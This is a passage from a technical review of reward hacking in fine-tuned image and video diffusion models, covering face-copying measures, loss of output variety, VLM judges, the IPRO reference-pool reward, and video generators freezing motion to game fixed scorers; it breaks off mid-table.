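He and colleagues used groups of 24. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, used 64 images per prompt and embeddings from DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgements of visual similarity. Because gaming gets worse as training continues, they compared methods at the same training score rather than after the same number of steps. Some of their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, fine-tuned on GenEval, are below.

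| Generator | GenEval score | Variety, GenEval prompts | Variety, DrawBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 0.302 | 0.274 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.155 | 0.189 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.95 | 0.109 | 0.143 |

Some of the variety lost on GenEval prompts may reflect real improvement. The base model often drew the wrong number of objects or put them in the wrong place, and removing those mistakes makes the images more alike. That explanation is less convincing for DrawBench, a general prompt set that was not the training target. There, Flow-GRPO lost 31% of the base model's variety and DiffusionNFT lost 48%.

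An average pairwise distance can hide a partial collapse. Four images have an average distance of 0.175 if all six pairs are 0.175 apart, but also if three of the images are near-copies 0.05 apart and the fourth is 0.30 from each of them. Plotting the individual distances distinguishes the two cases.

High variety does not establish quality either, because meaningless random outputs also vary a great deal. The embedding used to measure variety can also become a training target. One of Passaro and colleagues' methods, for example, adds variety measured with DreamSim to the reward. DreamSim combines several networks, so for the main comparison they measured variety with its OpenCLIP part, which none of their methods trains on. They also excluded results that used an encoder closely related to one in the reward.

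### Look at the highest-scoring samples

A developer can sort a few thousand outputs by training score and look at the top hundred. Fine-tuning makes high-scoring images more common, so flaws in these images are an early sign of what later outputs will look like. The developer can then look at the images on which the training scorer and a held-out scorer disagree most. A random sample is also necessary to show how common a flaw is, since the top hundred images show only what kind of flaw to expect.

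For faces, the most informative prompts conflict with the reference photograph. Xu and colleagues found that several specialised face generators could not make a person smile if the reference showed a neutral expression, and often could not change the head pose or even the direction of gaze. *AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026) tested a generator that places several people at chosen positions. An intermediate version had a high similarity to the reference, 0.836, but when the prompt asked for line art, the face still looked like a pasted photograph.

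This test's weakness is that it depends on what the viewer notices. Developers who expect an improvement may overlook a slow drift in colour, and they can't see mode collapse in single images. Comparing grids of outputs from different noise with the base model's outputs helps with both problems.

### Ask people in blind comparisons

Developers show people unlabelled outputs from the base model and the fine-tuned generator for the same prompt, in random order. If copying is a concern, participants should also see the reference photograph, because they can't recognise a copy without seeing the original.

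Human raters need narrower questions than "Which image is better?", because a striking colour can outweigh a rigid face in an overall judgement. Xu and colleagues had ten participants rank the outputs of five methods in 230 cases, with separate rankings for identity, copying, match with the prompt and aesthetics. For copying, they asked participants to consider expression, head pose and lighting.

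Small studies have a wide margin of error. If people prefer the fine-tuned generator in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The uncertainty is greater if five people make all 100 judgements, because each person's taste affects twenty of them. Comparisons of single images also don't reveal a loss of variety, so some comparisons should use a group of outputs from each generator.

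### A copy-paste measure for faces

Xu and colleagues also built MultiID-Bench, a test for copying with 435 cases. Each case has a real photograph of one to four people (the "true photograph"), a separate reference photograph of each person, and a prompt that describes the true photograph. The generator receives the references and the prompt. The measure is whether each generated face is closer to that person's face in the reference photograph or in the true photograph.

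Let $\theta_{gt}$ be the angle between the embeddings of the generated face and the true photograph, $\theta_{gr}$ the angle between the generated face and the reference, and $\theta_{tr}$ the angle between the two photographs. The copy-paste measure is

$$\text{CP} = \frac{\theta_{gt} - \theta_{gr}}{\theta_{tr}},$$

with a small minimum on the denominator to avoid division by zero. An exact copy of the reference has $\theta_{gr} = 0$ and $\theta_{gt} = \theta_{tr}$, so it scores 1. An exact match with the true photograph scores −1, and a face equally far from both scores 0.

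Suppose the two photographs have a similarity of 0.52 (58.7°). A generated face has a similarity of 0.70 (45.6°) to the reference and 0.45 (63.3°) to the true photograph, so its score is $(63.3 - 45.6)/58.7 = 0.30$. A second face has similarities of 0.55 (56.6°) and 0.50 (60.0°), so its score is 0.06. A test against the reference alone would rank the first face higher, although the second looks more like the person in the scene the prompt describes.

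The table shows results for one person per image. The AnyPhoto row comes from Yuan and the others from Xu and colleagues.

| Method | Similarity to true photo | Similarity to reference | CP (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID | 0.464 | 0.734 | 0.337 |
| WithAnyone | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.144 |
| UMO | 0.458 | 0.732 | 0.359 |
| DreamO | 0.454 | 0.694 | 0.303 |
| PuLID | 0.452 | 0.705 | 0.315 |
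| AnyPhoto | 0.448 | 0.600 | 0.176 |
| GPT-4o | 0.425 | 0.579 | 0.178 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.365 | 0.475 | 0.142 |
| UNO | 0.304 | 0.428 | 0.141 |
| Pasted reference | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

UMO, which Cheng and colleagues trained with a face-similarity reward, has the highest CP of any method in the table. Xu and colleagues do not specify whether they tested the version built on UNO or on OmniGen2, but both base models had a CP of about 0.14. This comparison provides evidence on copying, which Cheng and colleagues' own measurements lacked. UMO's images also became more similar to the true photograph, so part of the gain may be real, but WithAnyone reached the same similarity with far less copying.

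High similarity to the true photograph does not rule out copying. Xu and colleagues use this similarity as their main identity score because, they argue, it penalises copying, but a pasted reference scores 0.521 in the last row of the table, higher than every generator. In Yuan's experiments with three or four people per image, a developer who looked only at this score would have chosen the intermediate version with pasted-looking faces, which scored 0.494 for similarity and 0.518 for CP, over the finished AnyPhoto, which scored 0.424 and 0.186.

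CP alone is no better, because a generator that draws the wrong person can also score near 0. Yuan's simplest version had a CP of 0.002 but a similarity to the true photograph of only 0.160. Xu and colleagues therefore rank methods by CP only if that similarity exceeds 0.40, or 0.35 for images with several people.

WithAnyone and AnyPhoto reduce copying by training on pairs of different photographs of the same person, so reproducing the input no longer gives the right answer. In WithAnyone, half of the samples in one training phase are such pairs. Adding this phase lowered CP from 0.239 to 0.161 and barely changed similarity to the true photograph (0.406 and 0.405). Yuan also added a face-similarity loss and found that copying generally increased with the weight of that loss, though CP stayed below 0.2.

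The two methods have an advantage on this benchmark. They trained on the collection from which Xu and colleagues drew the test cases, though the training and test sets have no people in common. Both also trained with ArcFace, one of the three networks used to compute the scores. A model's prior knowledge can also distort the results. Many of the images with three or four people show the casts of television series, and GPT-4o scored unusually well on them. In one case it drew a cast member who was not among the references.

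CP correlated at 0.44 with participants' rankings for copying, and the identity score correlated at 0.33 with their rankings for identity. Both correlations are moderate at best, though disagreement among the participants may partly explain why they aren't higher. CP detects expression and pose only as far as the face embedding retains them, so developers also need to measure head angle and expression directly. CP also requires a true photograph, which exists for a benchmark but not for a new scene that a user invents.

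### Ranking the output against look-alikes

A generated image's high similarity to a reference may only mean that both show the same kind of subject, not the same individual. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a beagle with a distinctive spot on its head. Two generated beagles had high CLIP similarity to the reference even though they lacked the spot.

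Their test uses a gallery of real photographs, typically ten similar subjects with about ten images each, none of which the generator has received as a reference:

1. Generate an image of one subject from its reference photographs.
2. Rank the gallery by similarity to the generated image.
3. At each position that holds a photograph of the right subject, compute the share of right photographs up to that point, and average these shares.

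If the right subject has three photographs in the gallery and they rank first, second and fourth, the result is $(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92$. The final score is the mean over all generated images.

Kilrain and colleagues tested seven methods on animals, birds and cars, but not on human faces. Real photographs scored about 0.79 and generated images averaged about 0.35 with a network specialised in recognising individual animals. CLIP similarity was around 0.8 for all seven methods, so it barely distinguished them.

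This test fails on near-copies. When a generator merely edited the reference photograph, its output received an almost perfect ranking because it kept details such as a zebra's stripes. Kilrain and colleagues show this in examples but do not measure how often it happens. They advise against using the ranking alone and recommend combining it with checks such as whether the image follows the prompt.

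### Vision-language models as judges

A VLM judge can answer questions that no specialised scorer covers, such as whether a person is smiling as the prompt asked. Developers validate the judge by having people answer the same questions about the same images and counting how often its answers match theirs. They should compare that figure with how often two people agree, as with ImageReward's 65%.

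They also need to correct for chance. Suppose people mark 10 of 100 images as copied, and the judge never marks any. It agrees with people 90% of the time but has found nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here both are 0.9, so $\kappa = 0$. The images should include outputs of the fine-tuned generator, because a judge that agrees with people about the base model's images may fail on the new kind of image that training produces.

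VLM judges are weak at recognising individuals. Xu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL to rate subject consistency on OmniContext, instructing it to consider only facial features. They conclude that pose, expression and background influence such models more than identity does. The judge gave FLUX.1 Kontext 8.60 out of 10, but the model scored only 0.324 for similarity to the true photograph on MultiID-Bench. InstantID scored 5.49 and 0.464 on the same measures. Across the 14 methods with both scores, the rank correlation is about −0.47. Some disagreement is natural because the two tests use different images, but a negative correlation suggests that the judge is poor at assessing identity. GPT-4o has a similar weakness with animals, as it also gave the beagles without the spot high scores for preserving the subject.

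Style and wording can also bias a judge. In Hong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave oversaturated images higher scores for beauty, and in Black and colleagues' counting experiment, text in the image misled LLaVA. A judge may also favour the first of two images, which swapping them reveals, or tend to answer yes, which reversing the question reveals.

The choice of judge model can change whether a reward appears to help. Using GPT-4.1 as the judge, Cheng and colleagues found that their face reward improved UNO on OmniContext and barely changed OmniGen2. Xu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL on single-person prompts and gave UMO, which uses that face reward, an overall score of 6.79, below both UNO (7.04) and OmniGen2 (8.34). The prompts and instructions also differed, so the judge may not be the only cause.

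Once a judge supplies the reward, it is no longer an independent test. Suppose it passes every good image and also, by mistake, one kind of flawed image. A generator that produces only good images and one that produces only that flawed kind would both have a pass rate of 100%, and training may favour whichever kind is easier to produce. Rewording the question helps little because the same network answers it. Using a held-out judge to choose the best of many checkpoints causes a milder form of the same problem, so the final comparison needs another judge, or people, with no part in that choice.

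### Reading a score sheet

The figures in this example are invented. A team fine-tunes a portrait generator to raise ArcFace similarity to one reference photograph. The team tests the generator on people for whom it also has a true photograph. The similarity between the reference and the true photograph is 0.52.

| Measure (invented data) | Base model | Step 500 | Step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace similarity to reference (training score) | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
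| Second network, similarity to reference | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Second network, similarity to true photo | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CP, from the second network | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Smiles when the prompt asks for one | 71% | 74% | 22% |
| Spread of head angles (standard deviation) | 18° | 17° | 6° |
| Variety within a group | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| PickScore | 21.2 | 21.5 | 21.6 |
| VLM judge: "same person" | 70% | 82% | 97% |
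| People prefer it to the base model (200 comparisons) | – | 62% | 47% |

Up to step 500, the improvement looks real. Similarity to the true photograph rises almost as much as similarity to the reference, copying hardly changes, and the generator still follows requests for a smile. The 62% preference has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

After step 500, the training score rises twice as much as it did before, but similarity to the true photograph rises by only 0.03, which copying alone could produce. Similarity to the reference also rises when measured with the second network, but it would for a pasted face too. PickScore and the VLM judge's score also rise, because neither measures variety across outputs or changes in expression. The outputs have lost smiles, head angles and variety, which suggests gaming, and people no longer prefer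 them to the base model's.

The team should keep the checkpoint from step 500. They can't tell from the sheet whether the generator at step 2,000 copies the reference or has collapsed onto one frontal, neutral pose, since either would narrow the range of head angles. Testing it with a new reference photograph, taken in profile, would show which it is.

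## Does scoring against a pool of reference faces stop copying?

Scoring against a pool of reference faces removes most of the advantage a generator gains by copying a single reference photograph, but it does not reward the generator for varying its faces. In the main published test, a video generator fine-tuned with a pool and no KL penalty still produced stiff faces in more than half of its clips.

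That test comes from Shen and colleagues, who presented Identity-Preserving Reward-guided Optimization (IPRO) at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. IPRO fine-tunes image-to-video generators, which turn a picture into a video that starts from it. If the face in the picture is small and the person jumps or turns, errors add up from frame to frame until the clip seems to show someone else. Shen and colleagues argue that adding identity networks would not solve this, because the first frame already contains the face and the hard part is preserving it in later frames.

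### How IPRO works

Each training clip supplies its own pool, which consists of the ArcFace embeddings of the faces in its frames. One update goes as follows:

1. Give the generator the clip's first frame, a prompt and pure random noise.
2. Run all eight sampling steps and decode the result into a clip.
3. Compare every generated face with every face in the pool and average the similarities.
4. Send the gradient of this average back through the last four sampling steps.
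5. Add a KL penalty over the same steps and update the weights.

If $\hat{x}_i$ is the face in generated frame $i$, $x_j$ is the face in true frame $j$, and $\phi$ is ArcFace, the score for one frame and the reward for the whole clip are

$$s_i = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F}\cos\big(\phi(\hat{x}_i), \phi(x_j)\big), \qquad R_{\text{face}} = \frac{1}{F'}\sum_{i=1}^{F'} s_i,$$

where $F$ and $F'$ are the numbers of true and generated frames.

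Earlier methods compared a generated face either with one reference image, which encourages copying, or with the true frame from the same moment. Comparing matching frames gives little training signal when training starts from a noised copy of the true clip, because the generated frame is already close to the true one. Starting from pure noise avoids this problem. It also trains the generator on its own output, so training includes the gradual drift that occurs in use.

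A reward could also compare each frame with the one before it. Shen and colleagues tried this on Wan 2.2 A14B, an open video generator, and reached a FaceSim of 0.613, compared with 0.694 for IPRO. They explain that this reward passes errors on because a frame scores well by matching the previous one even after that one has drifted, whereas the pool of reference faces stays fixed.

They fine-tuned A14B, Wan 2.2 5B and an in-house 15-billion-parameter generator, using 100 updates of 64 clips each. On A14B, FaceSim was 0.659 when they sent the gradient through one step, 0.694 with four steps and 0.697 with five, so they chose four to save computation.

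| Generator | FaceSim, before → after | Dynamic degree, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| In-house, 15B | 0.477 → 0.696 | 8.93 → 8.31 |
| Wan 2.2 5B | 0.379 → 0.546 | 27.79 → 27.26 |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 0.578 → 0.694 | 19.45 → 19.17 |

FaceSim here is the similarity between the generated frames and the input image, measured on 600 test scenes with small faces. Dynamic degree, from the video benchmark VBench, measures how much the picture moves. It fell slightly on all three generators, which would be consistent with somewhat stiffer clips, but it covers the whole picture, so it is weak evidence about expressions.

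### What averaging does to the reward

Scale every embedding to length 1, and let $e$ be the embedding of a generated face and $r_1, \dots, r_F$ those of the pool. A cosine is then a dot product, and the average over the pool becomes

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F} e \cdot r_j \;=\; e \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F} r_j\Big) \;=\; e \cdot m,$$

where $m$ is the pool's mean vector. However many faces the pool contains, it therefore acts on the generator as a single vector. ID-Aligner's version for one person, which compared a generated face with the average of five embeddings, differs from this only in the length of that vector.

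Suppose a pool has two faces, A and B, whose embeddings are 60° apart, so their similarity is 0.5. An exact copy of A scores $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$. A face whose embedding lies midway, 30° from each, scores $\cos 30° = 0.866$, so copying no longer earns the highest score. The 60° angle is realistic for separately taken photographs, since two photographs of the same person have an average similarity of 0.521, or about 59°, in the benchmark that Xu and colleagues built to measure copying.

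Larger pools reduce the advantage of copying further. If all $F$ faces have the same similarity $\rho$ to one another, a copy of one of them scores $1/F + (1 - 1/F)\rho$. A new photograph that resembles each of them equally well scores $\rho$. The copy's lead is the difference,

$$\frac{1 - \rho}{F}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the lead is 0.5 for a single reference, 0.25 for two and 0.01 for fifty.

The score is now highest for an embedding in the direction of $m$, so a generator could drift towards an average face, with a neutral expression and smoothed features, that is moderately close to every face in the pool. This is an inference from the formula. Shen and colleagues do not report average-looking faces, and nobody knows whether any realistic face has an embedding in exactly that direction.

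A related system gives the inference some support. In *Reinforcement-Guided Synthetic Data Generation for Privacy-Sensitive Identity Recognition*, Jia, Du and colleagues (2026) generate images of people to train recognition networks. Their main reward is the similarity between a generated image and the mean of a person's stored reference features, so it is effectively a pool reward. They warn that this reward may confine the generator to a limited region of the feature space, so they add two others. One favours images that resemble the references but not each other, and the other sets a target for how widely the images should spread.

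Networks trained on faces generated with only the similarity reward averaged 78.18% accuracy in face verification. Adding the coverage reward raised this to 78.65%, and adding the spread target raised it to 79.07%. These gains are small and measure how useful the images are for training a recognition network, so they do not show whether the similarity reward alone produced average faces.

The pool formula has another weakness, which matters more for video. It scores each frame separately, so it doesn't reward changes from one frame to the next. Suppose the true clip in the two-face example shows A in its first frame and B in its second.

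| Generated clip | Pool score |
|---|---|
| A, then B (the true clip) | 0.75 |
| A, then A (frozen copy) | 0.75 |
| Midway face in both frames | 0.866 |

The reward gives the true clip and a frozen copy the same score, and it gives a frozen average face a higher score than either. With any pool, freezing the highest-scoring face from the true clip scores at least as well as the real footage, because the clip's score is the average of its faces' scores and at least one face must match or exceed that average. Scoring against a pool therefore removes the input image's special advantage but still leaves an incentive to generate a motionless face.

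A term like the one for coverage could help. If we subtract 0.25 times the similarity between the two generated frames, the true clip scores 0.625, the frozen average face 0.616 and the frozen copy 0.50. If the weight is too large, the reward would favour generated faces that are less alike than the real ones. IPRO has no such term and relies on the KL penalty.

### Removing the pool or the KL penalty

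Shen and colleagues trained A14B with the pool alone, with the penalty alone, and with both. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, judge whether each clip from the evaluation set showed reward hacking.

| Version | FaceSim | Judged as hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.578 | 7% |
| Pool, no KL penalty | 0.754 | 58% |
| KL penalty, no pool | 0.739 | 52% |
| Pool and KL penalty | 0.694 | 10% |

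Removing either the reference pool or the penalty brought the stiff faces back. In one example, the prompt asked for the eyes to open. They opened with the full method, but with either safeguard removed, the face stayed close to the input image.

The paper doesn't include a version with neither safeguard, so we can't tell how much each would reduce hacking by itself. It also doesn't specify what score the version without the pool used, though the description of the fault suggests it was similarity to the input image.

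Similarity to the input image was highest with a pool and no penalty, even though the reward no longer targeted that image specifically. This may be because all the faces in the pool come from one short clip, and in image-to-video training the input image is normally that clip's first frame. If the person hardly moves, the pool's mean vector is close to the input image's vector, so rewarding similarity to the mean almost amounts to rewarding copying. The incentive to hold still would also raise similarity to the input image. Both explanations are inferences, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

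The strength of the penalty matters a great deal. Shen and colleagues varied its weight relative to that of the reward:

| KL weight ÷ reward weight | FaceSim | Judged as hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.754 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.722 | 52% |
| 10 (the final choice) | 0.694 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.637 | 9% |

Increasing the pool from 1 to 10 reference faces cut the hacking rate by 42 percentage points and lowered FaceSim by 0.027. Increasing it from 10 to 100 cut the hacking rate by one more point and lowered FaceSim by twice as much as the first increase did. With a weak penalty, the pool did no better than the full penalty without a pool. A much stronger penalty might also control copying without a pool, but the paper reports no such run.

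### The VLM judge and its question

The hacking rates depend on one model's answers to one question. The question first describes the fault, a face that stays too rigidly consistent with the first frame. The judge must then consider facial motion, stiffness, whether the amount of movement suits the content, and visual artefacts, and answer only yes or no.

A question that describes a fault at such length may make the judge more likely to find it. The published wording also omits the prompt used to generate the clip, so a judge given only that wording would have no information that the eyes were supposed to open. Faces in the test scenes are small, which makes expressions hard to see. Shen and colleagues do not report how often people agreed with the judge.

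These weaknesses affect the absolute rates more than the comparison between versions. The judge received the same question for every version, and a fall from 52% to 10% is too large to be noise. If the judge rated one clip for each of the 600 scenes, the full method's 10% and the base model's 7% correspond to 60 and 42 clips. Chance alone could produce a difference of about that size, so we can't tell whether IPRO leaves faces slightly stiffer than the base model does. The base model reached 7% without any face reward, so some clips judged as hacking must be naturally still or misjudged.

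### Why a higher FaceSim can be worse

FaceSim compares the frames with the input image, so copying that image raises the score. In the ablation, the two versions with the most hacking have the highest scores. IPRO's lower score of 0.694 therefore doesn't show that it preserves identity less well.

The same bias weakens the comparison with other training methods. On A14B, preference optimisation (DPO) scored 0.628, GRPO 0.633 and ordinary training with an added face-similarity loss 0.639. Shen and colleagues interpret IPRO's higher score as better preservation of identity, but they give no hacking rates for the other methods, so some of the lead could come from stiffer faces.

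Real footage would be a useful comparison, because later frames also differ from the first when a real person talks and turns. If real clips averaged 0.70 on this measure, 0.694 would be about right and 0.754 would be too still. Without the average for real clips, we know only that the base model drifts and that some fine-tuned versions barely move.

Shen and colleagues also measured similarity with CurricularFace, a second face-recognition network that was not used in training. A14B's score on it rose from 0.581 to 0.699. A second network helps to rule out a pixel pattern that inflates only ArcFace scores, but it cannot detect copying.

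The user study avoids these problems but is narrower in scope. For 50 images from the small-face set, 96 volunteers saw the input image and two clips in random order, one from the base model and one from its fine-tuned version. They chose the better clip, or neither, for identity, visual quality, match with the text and amount of motion. They preferred the fine-tuned versions for identity and saw little difference on the other three. The study did not include the versions without the pool or without the penalty, so it supports IPRO as a whole but does not show what the pool adds. The volunteers also did not judge facial expression, and 50 images cover few kinds of movement, however many people judge them.

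### Pools as tests, and separate photographs as training data

Other researchers evaluate generated faces against several images of the person. *Omni-ID* (2024) compares each face with five images. *AnyID* averages similarity over five references taken from different angles, using both ArcFace and CurricularFace. Averaging keeps a copy of one image from scoring highest, but the score does not show that a model is copying. SkyReels-A2, which *AnyID* describes as strongly biased towards the reference image, scored 69.1 out of 100 with ArcFace, while the other three models compared with *AnyID* scored between 68.9 and 70.0.

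*AnyID* also showed human raters a pool of all available clips of a person and asked which of two generated clips better preserved that person's identity. A pair entered the training data only if the chosen clip also followed the prompt better. This works against copying, because a clip that preserves the face but follows the prompt less well cannot become the preferred example. Preference optimisation on 1,000 such pairs raised the ArcFace score from 72.6 to 73.2.

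A more common approach is to change what the generator receives during training. WithAnyone, a face generator by Xu and colleagues, trains partly on pairs of separately taken photographs of the same person, with one as the input and the other as the target, so copying the input does not reproduce the target. It also uses two losses on face embeddings. The first compares the output with the target photograph. The second pulls the output towards a reference photograph of the person and away from other people's faces, so it could still favour copying if the reference is also the input.

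*CanvasComposer* (2025) does something similar for group photographs. It takes one photograph of a scene as the target and cuts each person out of other photographs of the same scene, in which pose, viewpoint and lighting differ. For video, Xu, Liu and colleagues (not the WithAnyone team) take the reference images from other clips in the same source video in *Vera* (2026). They warn that references from the target clip itself can teach a generator to copy pose, background and layout. IPRO's pools come from the target clip and have the same lack of variety, although IPRO uses them for scoring rather than as input.

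*MoCha* (2026) does without a pool. It replaces a character in an existing video and rewards ArcFace similarity to the reference images, with the gradient going back through the last few sampling steps as in IPRO. To discourage pasting, it adds a pixel-by-pixel error against the true video:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - R_{\text{face}}) + \|V - \hat{V}\|_2,$$

where $V$ is the true video and $\hat{V}$ the generated one. A pasted face would have the wrong pose and lighting in most frames, so its error would be large. This suits character replacement, where the source video already fixes the motion. It would suit IPRO's task less well, because one photograph can have many valid continuations, and the error would penalise all but the one that was filmed.

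### What a pool requires

Each pool needs several images of one person. These are easy to get from video, since the frames of a clip usually show the same people and nobody has to label them. Collecting separate photographs takes more work. For WithAnyone, Xu and colleagues gathered about a million reference photographs of some 3,000 people, roughly 400 each. Most of the people are celebrities because the method relies on searching the web by name. *AnyID* uses 300,000 clips of 100,000 people, an average of three clips each.

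The images in a pool also have to differ. If all the faces have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, the pool is hardly better than a single photograph. Shen and colleagues kept clips in which at least 40% of the frames contain a detectable face and no object hides it, but they describe no filter for variety of pose or expression. One way to add such a filter is to follow the Vera data pipeline, which keeps only matches of moderate similarity, because a very low value may mean a different person and a very high one may mean a near-duplicate frame. The pipeline then picks a varied set from the remaining images, which yields about a million pairs of reference images and video.

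The pool also needs a balance of poses, because the average gives every frame the same weight. Suppose 80% of a pool's faces are frontal and 20% are in profile, and two faces have a similarity of 1 if they share a pose and 0.5 if they don't. A generated frontal face then scores 0.9 and a profile 0.6, so the reward would push the generator towards frontal faces even in clips where the real person turned away. With equal numbers of each pose in the pool, both would score 0.75.

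A clip with several people needs a separate pool for each person, or the average will mix their faces. The Vera pipeline groups the faces in a clip by person before it searches for references. Shen and colleagues show examples in which IPRO keeps several faces consistent, but they report no scores for such scenes.

Small or blurred faces are a further risk. IPRO's training clips contain no face larger than 100 by 100 pixels. If blur affects the embeddings, it also affects the pool's mean, and a sharper face could score lower than a blurred one. The pool also covers only faces, so a generator could still copy clothing, jewellery and accessories or let them drift. Shen and colleagues name these as open problems.

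Finally, a generator might overfit to the training clips. Shen and colleagues plot the face score on the training set over 200 updates, twice as many as they used for the final generators, and it is still rising at the end. They show no matching curve for hacking or for new faces, so the plot does not show when a rising score stops reflecting real improvement. The final training run used only 6,400 generated clips, which leaves little opportunity to memorise individual people, and FaceSim also rose on the separate evaluation scenes. A longer run would need reference pools from people and clips outside the training set to check for overfitting.

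## How do video generators game a fixed scorer, and does retraining it help?

Video generators often raise a fixed scorer's rating by producing clips that hardly move. Retraining the scorer during fine-tuning does not stop this on its own. In CoRe, the most detailed published attempt, clips still froze with retraining alone. They kept moving only when training also stopped raising the score of clips that already matched real ones.

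### Why still clips score well

Movement gives a generator more chances to make mistakes. A limb can bend the wrong way between frames, a face can gradually change, and fast motion can blur. A clip that repeats one good frame avoids these mistakes.

Many scorers also rate each frame separately and average the results, so repeating a clip's best frame never lowers its score. The same is true of the identity rewards that led to stiff faces.

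Consistency scores favour stillness more directly. A simple one averages the similarity of neighbouring frames,

$$C = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\cos(f_k, f_{k+1}),$$

where $f_k$ is a feature vector for frame $k$ and $N$ is the number of frames. A still clip scores 1, the maximum. Smoothness scores penalise abrupt changes between frames, and a still clip has none. VBench reports such scores alongside dynamic degree, which in the experiments below is the percentage of test clips that clearly move. If consistency and smoothness rise while dynamic degree falls, the clips are probably freezing.

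### Reports of lost motion from 2024 to 2026

Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues presented VADER in *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (July 2024). The method fine-tunes video generators by backpropagating gradients from a reward model, often an image scorer such as HPSv2. The researchers warned that scoring frames individually could make all frames identical. They saw no such collapse and suggested that the base model's original training prevented it. However, they reported no measure of motion, so they could have missed a smaller loss of motion.

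VideoAlign, the scorer that DanceGRPO used for video, dates from January 2025. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, trained it on 182,000 labelled comparisons to score visual quality, motion quality and text alignment separately. Its instructions specify a low motion score for largely static videos, but a still clip can satisfy most of the five other criteria they list, such as stability and clarity.

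Liu and colleagues acknowledge that VideoAlign can keep giving high scores while people see a marked drop in quality, though they do not report frozen videos. They attribute the problem to VideoAlign being differentiable. In one of their runs, the fine-tuned generator beat the base model on motion quality in 91% of comparisons but on text alignment in only 28%.

The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (October 2025) reported that training on the preference model HPSv3 alone made clips static, a shortcut that adding a motion reward counteracted. *Diffusion-DRF* (January 2026) described a more general decline. Training on PickScore soon pushed quality far below the base model's, while training on VideoAlign improved it at first and then gradually made it worse.

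The largest measured loss of motion comes from *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, August 2026), which fine-tuned Wan2.1 1.3B, a small open text-to-video model, with several rewards.

| Reward | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| VideoAlign | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign, with HPSv3 replacing its visual-quality score | 5.56 | 80.39 |
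| The same, plus a reward for measured motion | 75.00 | 84.13 |

In the third row, the generator had almost stopped producing movement, yet its overall benchmark score was more than 4 points above the base model's. The reward in the last row uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. Choi and colleagues' training method uses only scores, never the scorer's gradient, so differentiability can't be the whole reason generators game VideoAlign.

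*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) tested whether a scorer gives higher scores to clips with less motion. It compared the scorer's choices with those of a human majority on pairs that included clips with artificially disturbed or suppressed motion. An existing motion-quality score matched the human choice on only 20% of the pairs with mild suppression and 10% of those with extreme suppression. Guessing would match on 50%, so the score tended to be higher for the clips that people rejected. A scorer with an added input for changes between frames matched the human choice in 90% and 93% of cases.

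The same paper found that fine-tuning a video editor on the original reward cut motion by 61%, while the match with the text improved.

### Scorers that read latents

Most of these scorers need finished frames, so training takes a lot of computation. A video generator works on latents, so the program has to decode every frame and then send the gradient back through the decoder. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (Mi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often exhausts a processor's memory. Needing finished frames also limits training to the last sampling steps, when the movement in a clip is mostly settled.

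A latent scorer scores the latent directly, without decoding it into frames. *DOLLAR* (2024) used early versions, small networks trained to predict the HPSv2 or PickScore rating of the finished frames. Mi and colleagues instead built a scorer from the first eight blocks of a video generator, which already processes noisy latents. An attention layer condenses the blocks' output into one vector, which a small network turns into a score. After training on latents with random amounts of noise, this scorer judged motion quality correctly 85.46% of the time, compared with 78.8% for VideoAlign. Fine-tuning ran at least 1.4 times faster than with decoded frames.

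Training on noisy latents matters because a scorer can fail badly on inputs unlike those it learned from. Liu and colleagues used a latent scorer to steer sampling towards better motion. The steered clips won 74.6% of comparisons with the base model's clips when the scorer was trained on noisy latents, but only 38.6% when it was trained on clean ones.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, argue that latent scorers are especially easy to exploit, for three reasons:

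- Latents are continuous, so tiny changes can move the score.
- No decoder stands between the generator and the scorer. A pixel-based scorer can't react to a change in the latent that the decoder ignores, but a latent scorer can.
- The gradient has a short path, through one sampling step and, if scorer and generator share blocks, through features that the generator's own updates can alter.

Pixels are also continuous, so the first reason distinguishes latents from words but not from pixels. The other two are plausible, but Su and colleagues do not compare a latent scorer with a pixel-based one under the same training. The shortcut can also occur without a latent scorer, since Choi and colleagues' generator lost nearly all motion with scorers that rate finished frames. Training with a latent scorer doesn't always lead to the shortcut. Mi and colleagues report gains of up to 56 points in dynamic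 degree with theirs when they alternated reward updates with ordinary training on selected videos.

### What happened with a fixed latent scorer

Su and colleagues trained a latent scorer on preference pairs, froze it, and then fine-tuned Wan2.1 1.3B to score higher on it. Without an anchor to real video, the score reached about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like artefacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100.

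A second run added an anchor, the ordinary flow-matching loss on real videos. It failed more slowly:

| Step | Score | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
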